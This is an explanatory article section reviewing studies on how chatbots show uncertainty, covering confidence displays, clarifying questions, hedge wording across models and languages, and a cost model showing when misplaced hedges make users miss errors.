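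Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of verification and so saw less need for outside sources. One participant gave this reason for not checking, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". In the survey after the experiment, 12 people who saw the diagram explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw the shading.

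People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users in March 2025. Some took a percentage to be the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as a probability should expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong, but someone who thinks it means the answer has been checked may expect no errors.

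In June 2025, the same team showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble about confidence, source icons alone, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

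When people rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the signals regardless of whether the answers were correct, so an arbitrary signal affected people's judgement as much as actual correctness did, though neither had much effect.

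Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was right. After that, the type of signal no longer affected trust, which is unsurprising, since people no longer needed it to judge the answer. Whether the answer was right had a very large effect on trust (Cohen's d = 1.94). Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 points among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious signals may be safer. Trust may also have fallen further after high-confidence signals because they had raised it to begin with.

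The participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether the signals changed how much people check answers. In the team's survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways to verify an answer, far less common than looking for information elsewhere.

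### When the AI asks first

A chatbot can also be unsure what the user wants, and many now ask clarifying questions before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect what people do with the answer. Each of 180 people made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, with a list of requirements on the screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, chosen by the researchers from candidates written by GPT-5. The replies combined paragraphs that language models had written in advance. For each person, one reply met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

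People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, while the others spent 81. They accepted more of the correct replies without changes (76% against 61%), and more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They were more satisfied with the assistant but did not report trusting it more.

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. Without them, it picked between options at random, which gave people more to object to. Among the paragraphs that broke a requirement, people accepted 66% with questions and 57% without, which was not a significant difference.

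People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 72% of the faulty paragraphs on a topic it had asked about, and pointed out the broken requirement in 23%. On other topics, they accepted 59% and pointed out the broken requirement in 37%. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone would rather install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suits their answer but takes two weeks to arrive, even though the instructions required installation within one. The match with the person's answer seems to make the missed deadline harder to notice. A question that shows the AI is unsure about one thing can therefore make people less careful about something closely related.

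### Where a model's confidence comes from

People can understand an uncertainty display perfectly and still be misled if the estimate behind it is inaccurate. Researchers estimate a model's confidence in three main ways.

The first uses token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and divide each by the total of all four. If the model gives A 0.60 and the other three letters 0.20 between them, its confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. This is harder for a long answer, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. Many commercial models also don't reveal the probabilities.

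Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If 15 of 20 answers agree, confidence in the common answer is 75%. This method needs only the model's text, but it takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence, either as a number or in words such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, then hedges in words, with stated percentages the worst. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. The output-level bar and the diagram in the granularity experiment both used stated percentages, which may be one reason they did not help people find errors.

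Models also tend to state high confidence percentages. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more serious or the user sounds anxious, which is when an honest estimate may matter most.

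None of these methods measures truth directly. A model that has learned a common misconception may give it a high token probability, repeat it 20 times out of 20 and state it with confidence.

### Do a model's hedges mean anything?

A hedge could still be useful if the model used it consistently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was about 90% sure, users or software could learn what the word meant, odd as the choice would be. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were consistent in this way on 11 sets of questions.

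For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. The model's confidence in the sentence was

1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers).

They then averaged this over all sentences containing a given phrase. If the average for "I think" was 0.8 on history questions, they took "I think" to mean 80% confidence on those questions.

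The level of confidence that GPT-5's phrases stood for changed with the questions. Liu and Cohan estimated these levels from one set of questions. Their estimates differed from GPT-5's confidence in new sentences by an average of 11 percentage points on the same set and 26 points on other sets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks steadier, with average errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. Within a typical set of questions, the standard deviation of those levels was only 8% of the average. A phrase's meaning is easy to predict when every phrase means much the same thing, but such phrases give a reader little help in deciding which answer to check.

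Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across different sets of questions. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when they included unhedged sentences and 0.27 when they did not. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedged than from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

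Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when they were uncertain, so the results may not describe how models hedge without instructions. The test also measured a model's confidence by how well its answers agreed with each other. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites 2025 work in which further training made models' hedges match their confidence better.

How readers interpret hedges is another source of error. Terranova and colleagues collected 80 answers in each of several languages, worded with varying degrees of certainty, and asked native speakers how confident the AI seemed. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain wordings as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers rated the most certain wordings as less confident. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and the wordings were not exact translations,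 so the differences could come from the phrases as well as the readers. Either way, developers can't assume that a hedge that works well in English will work equally well in Japanese.

### When a bad hedge is worse than none

An uninformative hedge does harm if people act on it. Suppose that a user checks only hedged answers and that a check always finds an error. Let h be the share of answers with a hedge, k the share of all errors that fall among them, e the AI's error rate, B the cost of a missed error and c the cost of a check. The average cost per answer is

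h × c + (1 − k) × e × B.

Checking nothing costs e × B, so following the hedges beats checking nothing only if

k ÷ h > c ÷ (e × B).

The left side is the error rate among hedged answers divided by the error rate among all answers. In the earlier example, where a check cost $2, a missed error cost $10 and the AI was wrong 10% of the time, the right side is 2, so hedged answers must be wrong at least twice as often as the average answer.

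The table extends that example. In every row with hedges, the AI hedges on 20 of 100 answers, and the user believes the hedges are informative. "Misplaced" hedges appear on only one of the ten errors.

| Hedges | Errors missed per 100 answers | Cost per answer if an error costs $10 | Cost per answer if an error costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 if an error costs $10, 0 if it costs $30 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
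| Informative | 1.6 | $0.56 | $0.88 |
| Random | 8 | $1.20 | $2.80 |
| Misplaced | 9 | $1.30 | $3.10 |

When an error costs $10, random or misplaced hedges are worse than no hedges, because the user pays for 20 checks and finds only one or two errors.

The harm is greater when an error costs $30. If the AI never hedges, checking every answer is worthwhile, and the user catches every error. Once the AI starts to hedge, she assumes the 80 unhedged answers are safe and stops checking them. If the hedges are random, eight of those answers are wrong, and she misses all eight.

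*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of harm when an AI showed its confidence as a percentage. In the experiment, 126 people tried to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with advice from the AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

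| Average confidence shown | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

When the AI's confidence was off by ten points in either direction, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of its advice. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, as did 29% of those with the underconfident AI.

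Disclosing that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve people's results in a second experiment with 126 people, although someone who knows that an AI's percentages are ten points too high could in principle subtract ten. The researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. People followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also lost trust in its answers and rejected more of its right advice.

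### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots show the same warning all the time. Like a "90% sure" label on every answer, the warning doesn't help users choose which answers to check, but it could still make them more careful in general.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

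This is weak evidence about people who readily believe chatbots. The students rejected most of the advice even without a warning, so there was little room for a warning to make them more cautious. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether students were wrong to keep their first diagnosis. Among students who kept it, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

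The reminder to verify did better on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues found that people who saw it accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice than people who saw plain advice. It was also the only design to improve their combined measure of appropriate reliance. The reminder didn't identify the wrong advice, but an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, so a reminder to look again can be enough. The reminder did not significantly improve the combined measure when the task used a photograph of a jar, which people can't check in the same way.

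Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers compared three designs with plain advice on this measure, once for the LSAT and three times for the jars, each at a different threshold. Of these 12 comparisons, only the reminder's LSAT result was significant (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Their participants saw the warning four times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user may see it every day.
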